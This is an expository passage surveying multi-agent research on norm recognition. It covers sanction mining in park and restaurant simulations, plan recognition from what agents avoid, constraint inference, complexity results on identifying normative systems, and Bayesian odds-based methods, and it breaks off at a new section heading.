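### Littering in the park

The simplest case is a park where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few of them punish littering by shouting or shaking their heads. When an observer sees this, it retrieves the last few things the punished agent did. The number of events it retrieves is the window size. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, a later version of the same work, gives an example with a window of three and ten sanctions:

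| Events before the sanction | Episodes |
|---|---|
| eat, litter, move | 2 |
| litter, eat, litter | 2 |
| move, eat, litter | 2 |
| eat, litter, eat | 3 |
| eat, eat, litter | 1 |

Suppose the agent is interested only in acts that occur in at least half of the episodes. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It counts single acts. Eating and littering each occur in all ten episodes and moving in four, so it discards moving.
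2. It combines the remaining acts into pairs, including repetitions, because the park might allow people to drop litter once but not twice. "Eat, litter" occurs in all ten episodes, "litter, eat" in five, "eat, eat" in one and "litter, litter" in none. It keeps the first two pairs.
3. It combines these into sequences of three. "Eat, litter, eat" occurs in three episodes and "litter, eat, litter" in two, so it discards both.

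This leaves four candidates for what the park prohibits: eating, littering, eating and then littering, and littering and then eating. Raising the threshold to 100 per cent removes only the last one. Eating is harmless, but the program cannot rule it out because everyone who littered had also eaten.

Data miners usually judge a rule of the form "if X, then Y" by two numbers. Its support is the share of all episodes that contain both X and Y. Its confidence is the share of the episodes containing X that also contain Y. Suppose the observer has also seen 30 visitors eat, put their rubbish in a bin and go unpunished:

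| Rule | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| If someone eats, a sanction follows | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| If someone litters, a sanction follows | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Confidence distinguishes littering from eating, but the program uses neither figure. It calculates an "occurrence probability", which in the worked example is the share of punished episodes that contain the act. This is the confidence of the reverse rule, "if there was a sanction, someone had eaten". It is 100 per cent for both acts because the program ignores unpunished visitors.

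The 2010 version also removed very common events, such as moving, before mining. This shortens the search, but in a park where nearly everyone litters, it could remove littering too. The later version omits this step.

### Tipping in the restaurant

When somebody breaks an obligation, the cause of the sanction is an act that did not happen, and a search through the events before the sanction cannot find it. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, therefore compare punished episodes with unpunished ones. Their example is a restaurant where customers ought to tip. Suppose an observer has seen all or part of five visits:

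| Customer | Events | Waiter's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | order, eat, pay, leave | shouts |
| Ben | pay, leave | shouts |
| Cleo | arrive, order, eat, pay, tip, leave | none |
| Dan | eat, pay, tip, leave | none |
| Eva | arrive, order, eat | none |

The program takes these steps:

1. It looks for what the punished episodes have in common. Ada and Ben both paid and then left.
2. It finds the unpunished episodes in which someone also paid and later left. These are Cleo's and Dan's. Eva is still eating.
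3. It looks for longer sequences that these unpunished episodes share. Both contain "pay, tip, leave" and "eat, pay, tip, leave".
4. The act missing from the punished episodes is tipping, so the first candidate norm is that customers who have paid ought to tip.

Savarimuthu and colleagues write this candidate as O(*t*|*p*), which resembles a conditional obligation in dyadic deontic logic.

The same comparison could reveal the railway's stamping rule, which the n-BDI and EMIL-A agents missed. Fined passengers bought a ticket and boarded, while most of the others stamped their ticket before boarding. Because inspectors overlook some offenders, the unpunished group would include passengers who hadn't stamped their tickets. The agent would therefore have to accept an act that most, but not all, unpunished passengers performed.

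An observer doesn't know in advance whether a sanction punishes an act or an omission. If it applied the littering algorithm to the restaurant, it would suspect that paying and leaving were forbidden, since every punished customer had done both. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* suggests searching for obligations first to avoid such mistakes, but leaves this for future work.

### Asking whether a candidate is a norm

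Mining often produces several candidate norms with equal scores, so the agent asks a neighbour about them one at a time. In the park, it might ask whether eating is prohibited and, if the neighbour says no, whether littering is. When the neighbour confirms a norm, the agent records it and asks about the remaining candidates in case there are others.

Savarimuthu and colleagues give two reasons for an agent not to simply ask what the local norms are. The answer could be a long list of mostly irrelevant norms, and a stranger might lie. An agent with candidate norms of its own can ask a precise question and is harder to mislead, though a neighbour can still lie about each candidate. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask several neighbours, or deliberately break the suspected norm to see what happens.

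Unlike EMIL-A, the agent can suspect that a norm exists without hearing anyone state it. But to confirm the suspicion, it must ask a neighbour who understands the question and already knows the answer.

### How quickly the agents found the norms

The main park simulation had 100 agents, of whom 46 littered, 50 did not, and four punished littering. When agents could check candidate norms only with a punisher, all of them had identified the norm by iteration 91. When they could ask anyone who already knew the norm, they needed seven iterations.

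Most of this speed comes from agents that had learned the norm and could confirm it for others. Mining also saves little effort in a park with three possible acts, since an agent could ask about each one. It would be more useful where agents can do hundreds of things. Tests with up to 24 kinds of event gave consistent results.

In the restaurant simulation, 25 customers tipped, 21 did not, and four waiters punished some of those who didn't. Savarimuthu and colleagues varied how far the agents could see, how much they remembered and how many neighbours they asked. More of each led to faster identification. The window size affected accuracy, measured over 20 attempts:

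| Window size | Attempts in which tipping was the only candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 85% |

With a window of one, tipping was one of several candidates in a further 65 per cent of attempts, and the agent missed it in the remaining 30 per cent. A window of ten was no better than a window of five, because at most five events could precede a sanction in this restaurant. A designer who doesn't know how long the relevant sequence is can't choose the window size this way.

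Higher thresholds leave fewer candidate norms but can discard the real one. The obligation algorithm has one threshold for punished episodes and one for unpunished episodes. It produced 57 candidates with both at 50 per cent and nine with both at 100 per cent. In the 2010 park experiment, Savarimuthu and colleagues describe an agent that observed eating before every sanction but littering before only half of them. At 100 per cent, its only candidate was a ban on eating, although the punishers objected only to littering.

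Agents can adjust some of these settings themselves. One restaurant agent with a fixed memory length of five found the tipping norm after 99 attempts, whereas an agent that extended its memory after each failure found it after 28.

### When the punishers stop

Agents recheck their norms at regular intervals and delete any that they can no longer infer. In one restaurant experiment, the waiters stopped punishing at iteration 300 and resumed at iteration 600. The agents began to drop the tipping norm around iteration 400, and by iteration 500 none of them held it. Some had identified it again by iteration 700, and all had by iteration 850.

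Another experiment divided the park into four societies and let the punishers move between them. Some punished littering and others punished eating. In one society, both kinds of punisher had left by about iteration 463, and both norms had disappeared by iteration 560. Some agents dropped the norms after rechecking them, while others moved away and were replaced by newcomers who had never learned them.

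When punishers stayed in one place, it helped agents to remember the norms of places they had visited. On average, 77 per cent of agents with this memory had identified the local norm, compared with 47 per cent of those without it. An agent returning to a place could skip the mining and immediately ask whether the old norm still held.

### The norm that nobody breaks

Punishment may stop because nobody cares about the norm any more, or because everyone obeys it. The agent in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* cannot tell these cases apart, as the paper acknowledges, and deletes the norm in both. If others still enforce the norm, the agent may be punished and can then learn it again.

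The main objection to recognising norms from punishment is that the better people obey a norm, the less evidence of it there is. The number of sanctions an observer can see depends on how often people break the norm and how often someone punishes them for it. Passengers leave litter on trains every day but hardly ever pull the emergency brake without good reason. A newcomer would therefore probably learn the norm about litter first and might never learn the one about the brake, although breaking that norm does far more harm.

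Relearning a norm by being punished is tolerable when the punishment is mild, such as a waiter's scowl. *Using Event Calculus for Normative Reasoning of BDI agents* (Alrawagfeh, 2015) gives a more worrying example, in which an agent concludes that the prohibition on running red lights has lapsed because it has not seen anyone run one for some time.

### Alrawagfeh's agent and its list of permissions

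Alrawagfeh's remedy is for the agent to learn permissions as well as prohibitions. The agent stops treating running red lights as prohibited only after it has repeatedly seen drivers do so without being punished. An act has the status "unknown" if the agent has not identified it as prohibited, obligatory or permitted.

The agent stores the last eight events for each agent it observes. Sequences that recur before sanctions become candidate prohibitions, and those that recur without a sanction become candidate permissions. The agent then asks three other agents about each candidate and accepts the majority's answer. If it accepts a permission that contradicts a stored prohibition, it deletes the prohibition, and vice versa.

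Alrawagfeh also changed the agent's question to whether others would perform the act on its behalf, because some agents in an open system may have no concept of a norm and others may have reasons to lie. For example, an agent that wants a window open might say that opening it is allowed and let the questioner take the blame. Alrawagfeh's agent treats the act as prohibited if most others refuse to do it. If most offer to do it, the agent treats the act as permitted and declines the offers.

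This test can give misleading results. An agent may refuse a request because it is busy, or accept because it will break any norm if offered enough. Agents that receive many requests but no work may also stop replying.

The tests took place in a simulated restaurant with the newcomer, 20 customers who acted at random, and a supervisor who prohibited dropping things, smoking and yelling, and punished violations. In one test, half of the customers had no concept of a norm. The newcomer identified all three prohibitions after an average of 165.5 events when it asked about norms and 43.4 when it asked for offers. Much of this difference follows from the set-up, since half of the customers could not answer questions about norms.

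Another test compared the newcomer with an agent that deletes a prohibition after failing to infer it a given number of times. The supervisor lifted the ban on dropping things and introduced one on tipping. With a limit of ten failures, the comparison agent also deleted prohibitions that were still in force. Limits of 25 and 50 reduced these mistakes, but the agent took longer to notice that a ban had ended. According to Alrawagfeh, the newcomer, which used permissions, noticed sooner and did not make such mistakes.

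In a later test, however, the supervisor lifted the ban on smoking. When the newcomer noticed this at event 92, it also stopped recognising the ban on dropping things, which was still in force, and did not recognise it again until event 110. The tests also did not include a norm that almost nobody breaks, because customers who act at random break every norm fairly often.

Learning permissions in this way requires fairly strict enforcement. On a railway where inspectors are rare, an observer would see many people travel without tickets and go unpunished. It could conclude that travelling without a ticket is permitted, unless the agents it consulted corrected it.

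### From recognised norms to a choice of plan

Alrawagfeh connects the recognised norms to a BDI agent, which Savarimuthu and colleagues did not do in their papers. He writes the norms in the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true after a series of actions. The formula happens(*A*, *T*) means that action *A* occurs at time *T*, and other rules state what each action brings about. A prohibition is a rule stating that certain actions, in a certain context, bring about a punishment of a given size. This follows Anderson, who defined "ought" in terms of a sanction.

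When several plans could achieve a goal, the agent compares them as follows:

1. It copies its beliefs and adds each plan's actions to the copy, as if it had already carried them out.
2. It derives the punishments and rewards that would follow.
3. It calculates the plan's utility, which is the value of the goal plus any rewards, minus any punishments.
4. It chooses the plan with the highest utility, provided this is above zero. If several plans tie, it prefers the one that complies with the most permissions.

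Suppose reaching a destination is worth 10 and the penalty for running a red light is 15. Running the light has a utility of −5 and waiting has a utility of 10, so the agent waits. The calculation can also include past actions. If drivers lose their licences after running three red lights, an agent that has run two can foresee this penalty when it considers running a third.

The tie-breaking rule partly solves the problem of norms that nobody breaks. Suppose the agent has never seen anyone run a red light, but has often seen drivers wait without being punished. It classes waiting as permitted and running the light as unknown. Both plans have a utility of 10, so the rule makes the agent wait, even though it has not recognised the prohibition. This works only because the formula ignores the time each plan takes. If the designer subtracted utility for time spent waiting, the agent would run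 the light.

The recognition part also does not supply everything the reasoning part needs. The reasoning part can handle obligations, but the recognition part finds only prohibitions and permissions, so somebody would still have to supply obligations such as tipping or stamping tickets. The recognition algorithms return a sequence of actions but not the size of the punishment, which the agent needs to calculate a plan's utility.

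### Knowing a sanction when one sees it

All these agents can recognise a sanction from the start. In the simulations, the designer provides a list of events that count as sanctions, such as yelling and head-shaking. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that recognising sanctions is difficult in general and assume that the agent has learned to do so from experience. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* suggests using programs that detect emotions in faces, messages and emoticons.

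Detecting emotion would not be enough to recognise punishment. A waiter may shout because the kitchen is noisy, and an inspector who takes money from a passenger may be selling her a ticket rather than fining her. To tell a fare from a fine, the observer must already know something about the railway's rules, which it is trying to learn. A newcomer may also misread local gestures. EMIL-A's designers gave their agent the ability to understand "you must", and agents that infer norms from punishment similarly need some built-in ability to recognise it.

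With other sanctions, an observer sees no punishment at the time of the offence. A speeding fine may arrive two days later, when the observer no longer remembers the offence. People may also quietly think less of an offender, or avoid dealing with her again. The method therefore suits norms that people enforce openly and at once.

Even a clear sanction shows only that the punisher objects. In the park, punishers act on personal norms, which the rest of the group may not share. An agent that shouted at people for wearing hats could lead observers to suspect a ban on hats. Savarimuthu and colleagues expect observers to detect such rogue punishers by questioning neighbours, because a punisher can explain its reasons. But a punisher that sincerely objected to hats would confirm the ban, and so would any agent that had already learned it from that punisher.

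## Recognising norms from what others avoid

When every agent obeys the norms, an observer sees no punishments to learn from. Oren and Meneguzzi designed their method for this case. The observer watches how agents reach their goals and works out how else they could have reached them. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but none of them does, there may be a norm against changing there.

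Norms are hard to learn from agents that obey them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models hardly improved their beliefs about a norm by watching others comply with it.

Oren and Meneguzzi's method treats an omission as evidence of a ban only if the missing act belongs to a plan that would have achieved the agent's goal, so it ignores most omissions. For example, most passengers would achieve nothing by pulling a train's emergency brake, so the method ignores the fact that they don't pull it. But a passenger who lives beside the line could get home by stopping the train there. If such passengers never do, the observer has some evidence of a ban.

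### The three sets

The observer uses a plan library, which breaks a task such as travelling to Paris into smaller tasks and finally into actions. A planner starts with the task and finds the possible sequences of actions. A plan recogniser does the reverse, inferring the task from the observed actions, much as a parser works out the grammar of a sentence from its words.

A norm has the form F*ᵧz* or O*ᵧz*, where *y* is a task, called the norm's context, and *z* is a state or a smaller task. While an agent carries out *y*, F forbids *z* and O requires it. In the example, the context is travelling from one city to another, and the forbidden state is being in London.

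The program keeps three sets:

- **Possible obligations** contains every obligation the library can express at the start, and only shrinks.
- **Possible prohibitions** is empty at the start, and can grow or shrink.
- **Known non-prohibitions** is also empty at the start, and only grows.

After each journey, the program updates them as follows:

1. It recognises the traveller's plan.
2. It adds everything the traveller did to the known non-prohibitions.
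3. It generates all other plans with the same start and goal. Whatever these contain that the traveller left out becomes a possible prohibition.
4. It removes all known non-prohibitions from the possible prohibitions.
5. It removes from the possible obligations whatever the traveller did not do.

### Three journeys to Paris

Suppose a traveller from Aberdeen to Paris can change planes in London, Amsterdam or Dublin. The table shows only the cities a traveller might enter on the way. The first two travellers obey the norm against entering London, and the third breaks it.

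| After | Possible obligations | Possible prohibitions | Known non-prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | London, Amsterdam, Dublin, Paris | none | none |
| a journey via Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Paris | London, Dublin | Amsterdam, Paris |
| a journey via Dublin | Paris | London | Amsterdam, Dublin, Paris |
| a journey via London | Paris | none | London, Amsterdam, Dublin, Paris |

After two journeys, London is the only suspected prohibition. Paris remains a possible obligation because nobody can travel to Paris without arriving there. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that many of the remaining "obligations" will be things that agents cannot avoid, or conventions that they simply find useful. For example, if everybody brushes their teeth while getting ready for work, the program will list brushing teeth as a possible obligation.

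The last step of the update applies only within a context. The observer cannot learn from a journey to Paris what people must do on the way to Rome, so the program leaves the possible obligations for Rome unchanged. Likewise, the observer has to watch journeys to Rome before it suspects that London is banned on those journeys. Oren and Meneguzzi's example norm covers travel between any two cities, but their algorithm has no step that generalises from one pair of cities to all pairs.

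The third journey shows why the basic method works only if every agent obeys the norms. A single violation adds London to the known non-prohibitions, and no later evidence can remove it.

### Counting violations

To tolerate offenders, Oren and Meneguzzi replace the sets with two counters for each possible norm, one for evidence supporting the norm and one for evidence against it. The program lists a norm if the first count divided by the second is above a threshold.

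Suppose that 60 out of 100 travellers change in Amsterdam, 36 in Dublin and 4 in London:

| Possible prohibition | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 96 | 4 | 24 |
| Dublin | 64 | 36 | 1.8 |
| Amsterdam | 40 | 60 | 0.7 |

A threshold of 10 leaves only London, while a threshold of 1 would also ban Dublin. Oren and Meneguzzi don't explain how to choose the threshold, and a ratio of 24 does not tell the observer how probable the norm is. (Cranefield and colleagues later replaced the counting with a calculation of probabilities.)

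The published procedure also contains an error that would undo the extension. It never increases the counter for evidence against an obligation, so a single trip through London makes London a possible obligation. At the end, the program deletes any obligation and prohibition that contradict each other, so the ban on London would disappear. To fix this, an implementer has to count a journey that avoids London as evidence against an obligation to go there.

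The counters take up a lot of memory because the program needs them for every possible norm. With 100 cities there are 9,900 possible journeys, and each could have an obligation or a prohibition concerning each city, which makes almost two million possible norms and four million counters. A modern computer can manage this, but a state in the algorithm describes the whole environment rather than just a city. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and the program needs counters for each of them in every context. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest compressing the data, for instance by storing only the obligations that the program has already ruled out.

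### A test on a road network

Oren and Meneguzzi mention only an unpublished trial of a simpler version, in which the observer found the norms of a road network when all drivers complied. A master's student whom Oren supervised tested an early version in more detail. Lazzarin, in *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, simulated a network of 16 junctions with five forbidden roads. Three drivers who never broke the rules travelled between random destinations until they had made about 400 moves. Lazzarin repeated this 40 times for each condition and varied how often the observer saw where the drivers were:

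| The observer sees | Forbidden roads found, out of five |
|---|---|
| every move | almost always 5 |
| every second move | 3.7 on average |
| every third move | 1.4 on average |
| every fourth move | usually 0 or 1 |

The decline comes from mistakes in recognising plans. In one of Lazzarin's examples, the observer sees a driver at junction 9 and, two moves later, at junction 11. The driver went through junction 10, but could also have gone through junction 13 if the road from 9 to 13 were not forbidden. The observer considers both routes possible and picks one at random. If it picks the wrong one, it records the forbidden road as allowed and never corrects the error. The method therefore cannot distinguish its own wrong guesses from violations, and the basic version cannot recover from either.

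Lazzarin also built an observer that learns from violations, as Savarimuthu and colleagues' agents do. It made almost 11 mistakes per run, mostly by suspecting that allowed roads were forbidden, and he concluded that plan recognition was the better choice. The comparison is hardly fair, as he partly acknowledges, because the two observers worked under different assumptions and he could not find a good threshold for the violation-based one. That observer also knew only that somebody had recently broken a rule, whereas the agents in the park could see whom the punisher was shouting at.

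### Potholes and other reasons for avoidance

Even an observer that saw every move sometimes suspected that allowed roads were forbidden. Lazzarin noticed that these were nearly always the same roads, which were inconvenient for most journeys. Experienced drivers had no reason to use them, so a newcomer could only find out that they were allowed by trying them.

Oren and Meneguzzi try to exclude such cases by assuming that all agents share knowledge of the "natural rewards" in their environment, such as which road is full of potholes. The newcomer lacks only knowledge of the norms, such as that the police strictly enforce the speed limit on a certain road. However, the algorithm doesn't use the shared knowledge. It generates every plan that reaches the goal, however unpleasant, so it includes the potholed road among the possible prohibitions whether or not the observer knows about the potholes.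 Oren and Meneguzzi list differing costs among the causes of false positives and leave them for future work.

The costs would help only if the observer knew them for each driver. A cyclist may avoid a steep road that a motorist hardly notices, and a driver may avoid a particular street because a former husband lives there. Drivers may also avoid a road because of other agents, for example if it is jammed every morning. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that agents do not interfere with each other in this way.

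The shared plan library is just as strong an assumption. For the observer to suspect a prohibition, the library must contain the plans that the prohibition rules out. In some BDI agents, the designer enforces a prohibition by omitting those plans. An observer with such a library could not notice that others were avoiding them.

The basic method also has difficulty with the ticket norm. It keeps buying a ticket as a possible obligation if every passenger stops at the machine, but deletes it when somebody with a season ticket walks past and boards. The railway requires passengers to have a ticket, and an observer cannot see whether they do. The method would also miss the fine for travelling without one, because Oren and Meneguzzi's norms have only a task as their condition and so cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations.

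Some false positives are side effects of real norms. Suppose the only way to reach a village is through two forbidden streets. Nobody who obeys the norms enters the village, so the program lists it as forbidden too. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this harmless because an obedient agent could not get there anyway. But it matters to an agent that can choose to violate norms. A doctor deciding whether to drive through a forbidden street to reach a patient in the village would count entering the village as a second violation, and might wrongly decide against the visit.

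Conversely, agents may avoid something that no norm forbids. If every onward flight from Manchester went to London, law-abiding travellers would avoid Manchester as well. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) examines this problem for robots that learn from safe demonstrations. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, such as driving towards a tree too fast to stop. A careful driver avoids these states as well as collisions, so a robot that learns from the driver's behaviour learns to avoid both.

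### Only counting alternatives that would have been better

Machine learning researchers study almost the same problem, which they call constraint inference. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from a model of how an agent would behave without the unknown constraints, then looks for the constraints that make the observed behaviour most likely. Banning a state that the agent never entered removes all the routes through it, which makes the remaining routes, including the observed ones, more probable. The effect is largest for states that the agent would often have entered without the ban, so an unused short cut is stronger evidence of a constraint than an unused potholed road.

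Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply a similar idea to robots. Their program slightly varies the demonstrated behaviour to find alternatives that would have earned a higher reward. Because a competent demonstrator passed these up, the program treats them as examples of what the constraint excludes. It can therefore learn the constraint without anyone carrying out a dangerous action.

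This would deal with the potholes if the observer knows what the demonstrator values. Zhang and colleagues assume a known reward in their main setting, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same assumption as part of how the field defines the problem.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop this assumption and infer preferences and constraints together. In their test, some walkers on a six-by-six grid preferred grass and others preferred rocks, but none could cross water. From 20 unlabelled walks, the program correctly inferred that the water was off limits, but it also marked several dry squares as forbidden only because no walker had visited them. Having several kinds of walker helps with squares that only grass lovers avoid, which are probably just not grassy,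 but not with squares that are of no use to any walker.

The water in this test is also an obstacle rather than a norm, since the simulation makes it impossible to enter. A "constraint" in this literature can be a law, a wall or a safety margin. Oren and Meneguzzi's observer can at least rule out walls, because its plan library contains only plans that agents are physically able to carry out.

### Whether a newcomer can recognise the norms at all

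Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, ask when norm recognition is possible. In their model, a normative system specifies which combinations of actions are disallowed in each situation. The norms may change with circumstances, as a country's do when it goes to war. A newcomer sees only part of what happens and never sees the norms, but it knows a list of candidate systems, one of which is in force.

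They define two problems:

- **NC₁:** Will the newcomer always recognise the system in force if it watches for long enough? The answer is yes if there is a number *k* such that, after any history of at least *k* steps, no other candidate could have produced the same observations.
- **NC₂:** Is there any history that would allow the newcomer to recognise the system? The answer is yes if at least one history produces observations that no other candidate could have produced.

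If the answer to NC₁ is yes, so is the answer to NC₂, but the converse does not hold. The paper's example is a producer who can serve one customer at a time, either in a fixed rotation or from a queue in which whoever asked first is served first. Suppose that all customers want the same goods and ask again as soon as they have received them. Under both systems, Anna, Bob and the newcomer then receive their goods in that order, again and again. However long the newcomer watches, it cannot tell the two systems apart, so the answer to both problems is no.

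Suppose the newcomer may cancel its request and ask again. In a queue it loses its place, so Anna may come between Bob and the newcomer, whereas in a rotation it still comes straight after Bob. By cancelling at least twice, the newcomer can find out which system is in force, so the answer to NC₂ is yes. The answer to NC₁ is still no, because the newcomer might never cancel. Huang and colleagues then replace the rotation with one that moves forward two places at a time. This new rotation looks different from a queue whatever the newcomer does, so both answers are yes.

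NC₁ is in PTIME, which means that a program can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. The program searches for two endless histories, one under the system in force and one under a rival, that look the same to the newcomer, and it only has to consider pairs of situations. NC₂ is PSPACE-complete, as hard as the modal logics discussed earlier. For each history, the program must track the set of all situations that fit the newcomer's observations, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially. Huang and colleagues recommend trying the NC₁ test first, and the NC₂ test only if the answer is no.

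A designer would run these tests before letting strangers into a system, so the results do not measure how long a newcomer needs to recognise the norms. The problem size is the number of situations and candidate systems, which can be enormous. Huang and colleagues argue that giving the newcomer a list of candidates loses no generality, because the number of essentially different systems is finite. But a complete list could be so long that even a polynomial test would be too slow.

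Only a yes to NC₁ guarantees that an agent that only watches can recognise the norms. Huang and colleagues describe NC₂ as asking whether a newcomer can recognise the norms by "moving in a smart way", but their definition requires only that some history exists that reveals them. That history may depend on what other agents choose to do, and if they never do it, the newcomer learns nothing.

The definitions also make a prohibition impossible to recognise when an otherwise identical system without it is a candidate. Suppose the newcomer has two candidates that differ only in that the first forbids changing planes in London and the second allows it. Huang and colleagues treat norms as hard constraints, so nobody changes in London under the first system. But every journey that is possible under the ban is also possible without it, so no history can reveal the ban, and the answer to both problems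 is no. If changing in London is allowed, seeing one traveller do so is enough to rule out the ban.

Oren and Meneguzzi's sets have the same asymmetry, since they contain "known" non-prohibitions but only "possible" prohibitions. Still, a ban on travelling through London is more credible if a thousand travellers all avoid the city than if ten do, especially if London offers the cheapest flights. To use this evidence, the observer has to estimate how many travellers would have gone through London without a ban.

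## Weighing the evidence for a norm with probabilities

An observer that can estimate how many travellers would go through London if there were no ban can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable the ban is. Cranefield developed a method of norm recognition based on this rule in 2016 with Oren and Meneguzzi, who devised the plan-recognition method, and Savarimuthu, who had mined norms from sanctions. Their observer learns from what agents avoid and whom they punish, so it can cope with societies where agents don't always obey norms.

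### Candidate norms and their odds

The observer represents the world as a graph in which the points are states and the arrows are actions. A plan is a path from a start to a goal. As in plan recognition, the observer knows which plans are available and can infer the goal. A candidate norm restricts the path in one of six ways:

| Applies | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| always | go through Amsterdam at some point | never enter London |
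| to the next step | from Aberdeen, go straight to Amsterdam | from Aberdeen, do not go straight to London |
| after a certain state | once you have been in Dublin, go through Amsterdam later | once you have been in Dublin, stay out of London |

For each candidate, the observer keeps the odds that this norm exists rather than no norm at all. After each journey, it updates them:

new odds = old odds × *p*(journey | norm) / *p*(journey | no norm)

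Cranefield and colleagues use odds because ordinary probabilities would require a complete list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. But several norms can hold at once, and some have identical effects. If the only routes from Aberdeen to Paris go through Amsterdam or London, a ban on flying to London next has the same effect as an obligation to fly to Amsterdam next. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two norms, however many of these journeys it sees.

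The formula requires a model of how travellers choose. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, a traveller first lists all plans that reach the goal, then decides whether to comply with the norm. If the traveller decides to comply, they pick at random from the plans that don't violate the norm. Otherwise they pick at random from the whole list.

### Ten travellers through Amsterdam

This example uses invented numbers. Two equally short routes lead to Paris, one through Amsterdam and one through London. Without a norm, travellers split evenly between them. If a norm bans the London route, 90 per cent decide to comply and go through Amsterdam. Half of the remaining 10 per cent also go that way by chance, so 95 per cent of travellers take the Amsterdam route.

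| Journey | Probability with the ban | Probability without it | Odds of the ban multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| through Amsterdam | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| through London | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose the observer starts with odds of 1 to 100 and sees ten travellers go through Amsterdam. The odds multiply by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, and become 6.13 to 1. If the ban and no norm are the only two possibilities, the probability of a ban is 6.13/7.13, or about 0.86.

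One traveller through London would cut this to 0.38, but four more through Amsterdam would then raise it above its earlier value. The basic plan-recognition method would have permanently removed the ban from its list after the London trip.

Punishments add a second ratio to the calculation. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues assume that others notice 99 per cent of violations and punish 99 per cent of those they notice. They also assume a 1 per cent chance at any step that somebody punishes the traveller for private reasons. A punishment is then about 98 times as likely after a violation as after a permitted step, and the absence of punishment is about one-fiftieth as likely.

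If an eleventh traveller goes through London and nobody punishes her, the probability of a ban falls from 0.86 to about 0.01. If somebody does punish her, it rises to 0.98, because the punishment is stronger evidence for a ban than the violation is against it.

These figures depend on strict enforcement. If only one violation in twenty led to punishment, seeing no punishment would multiply the odds by just 0.95, so the observer would learn little from an unpunished journey beyond the fact that somebody had gone through London. An observer could therefore avoid concluding, as Alrawagfeh's agent might, that travelling without a ticket is permitted, but only if it knew how rarely inspectors board a train.

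### A hidden reason to prefer Amsterdam

Suppose no ban exists but flights through Amsterdam are cheaper, so 95 per cent of travellers choose them. Each journey through Amsterdam is then equally probable with or without a ban. The correct ratio is 1, so the odds should stay at 1 to 100 however many travellers take that route.

An observer that doesn't know about the prices will keep multiplying by 1.9, so it will grow more confident in the wrong conclusion as more travellers go through Amsterdam. After 20 travellers, 19 of them through Amsterdam, it will put the probability of a ban at 0.995.

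The observer can avoid mistaking a preference for a ban by treating a preference as a third possibility. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 1 per cent to a ban, 10 per cent to a strong preference for Amsterdam, and 89 per cent to neither. After ten journeys through Amsterdam, the probability of a ban is about 9 per cent and that of a preference about 90 per cent. The observer can almost rule out the possibility that there is neither a ban nor a preference, but a preference is still ten times as probable as a ban, as it was at the start.

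Punishments could break this tie, since cheap flights would not explain why anyone punishes passengers who go through London. Information about costs would help too. Cranefield and colleagues' formula lets a designer give cheaper plans more weight, but they weight all plans equally in their examples and leave the use of costs for future work. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) treats norms and desires together as possible causes of an action, as the third possibility requires, but somebody still has to decide how probable each desire is before the observer starts watching.

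### How well the observer learned to comply

Cranefield and colleagues ran each experiment 50 times, using a graph with 35 states. The observer watched up to 100 journeys, then planned its own, obeying the norms with the highest odds. It did so even if those norms were less likely than there being no norm, so it may have avoided things that were allowed.

Because different norms can have the same effect, the researchers scored behaviour rather than lists of norms. Precision is the share of the observer's own plans that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of all compliant plans that the observer would consider. Both rose quickly over the first ten journeys and slowly after that.

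The table compares the method with its two predecessors after 20 journeys. The first column shows how often the observed agent ignored the norms when it chose a plan:

| Norms ignored | Bayesian: precision / recall | Sanction mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
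| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian observer did far better than the others, but about a third of its own plans still broke a norm. In preliminary tests from 2015, Cranefield and colleagues had reported compliance of at least 70 per cent when there were many norms and up to 99 per cent when there were few, as long as violations were rare.

The zeros for plan recognition are partly due to the settings. Cranefield and colleagues used the version with counters and a threshold of 0.5, so the program listed a norm even if the evidence against it was almost twice as strong as the evidence for it. In the earlier example with 100 travellers, the program would have listed bans on London, Dublin and Amsterdam at this threshold, leaving no way to reach Paris. Cranefield and colleagues attribute the poor scores of both earlier methods to inferring many more norms than the Bayesian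 method, which inferred 18. Plan recognition did infer many more, 25 to 30, but sanction mining usually inferred fewer.

The effect of punishments is also less clear than the paper suggests. It concludes that they substantially improve recall, but when the agent ignored the norms 30 per cent of the time, punishments improved precision and lowered recall.

The graph raises a further doubt. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) reports that it was actually a tree, with 1,932 candidate norms, seven of them real. In a tree, only one path connects any two points without doubling back, so the observed agent can seldom have had a second route to reject, and evidence like that in the Amsterdam example would have been rare. The observer probably learned mainly from punishments and by ruling out candidates that the agent had broken. A road network with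 many alternative routes would test the method better.

### Searching through norms too numerous to list

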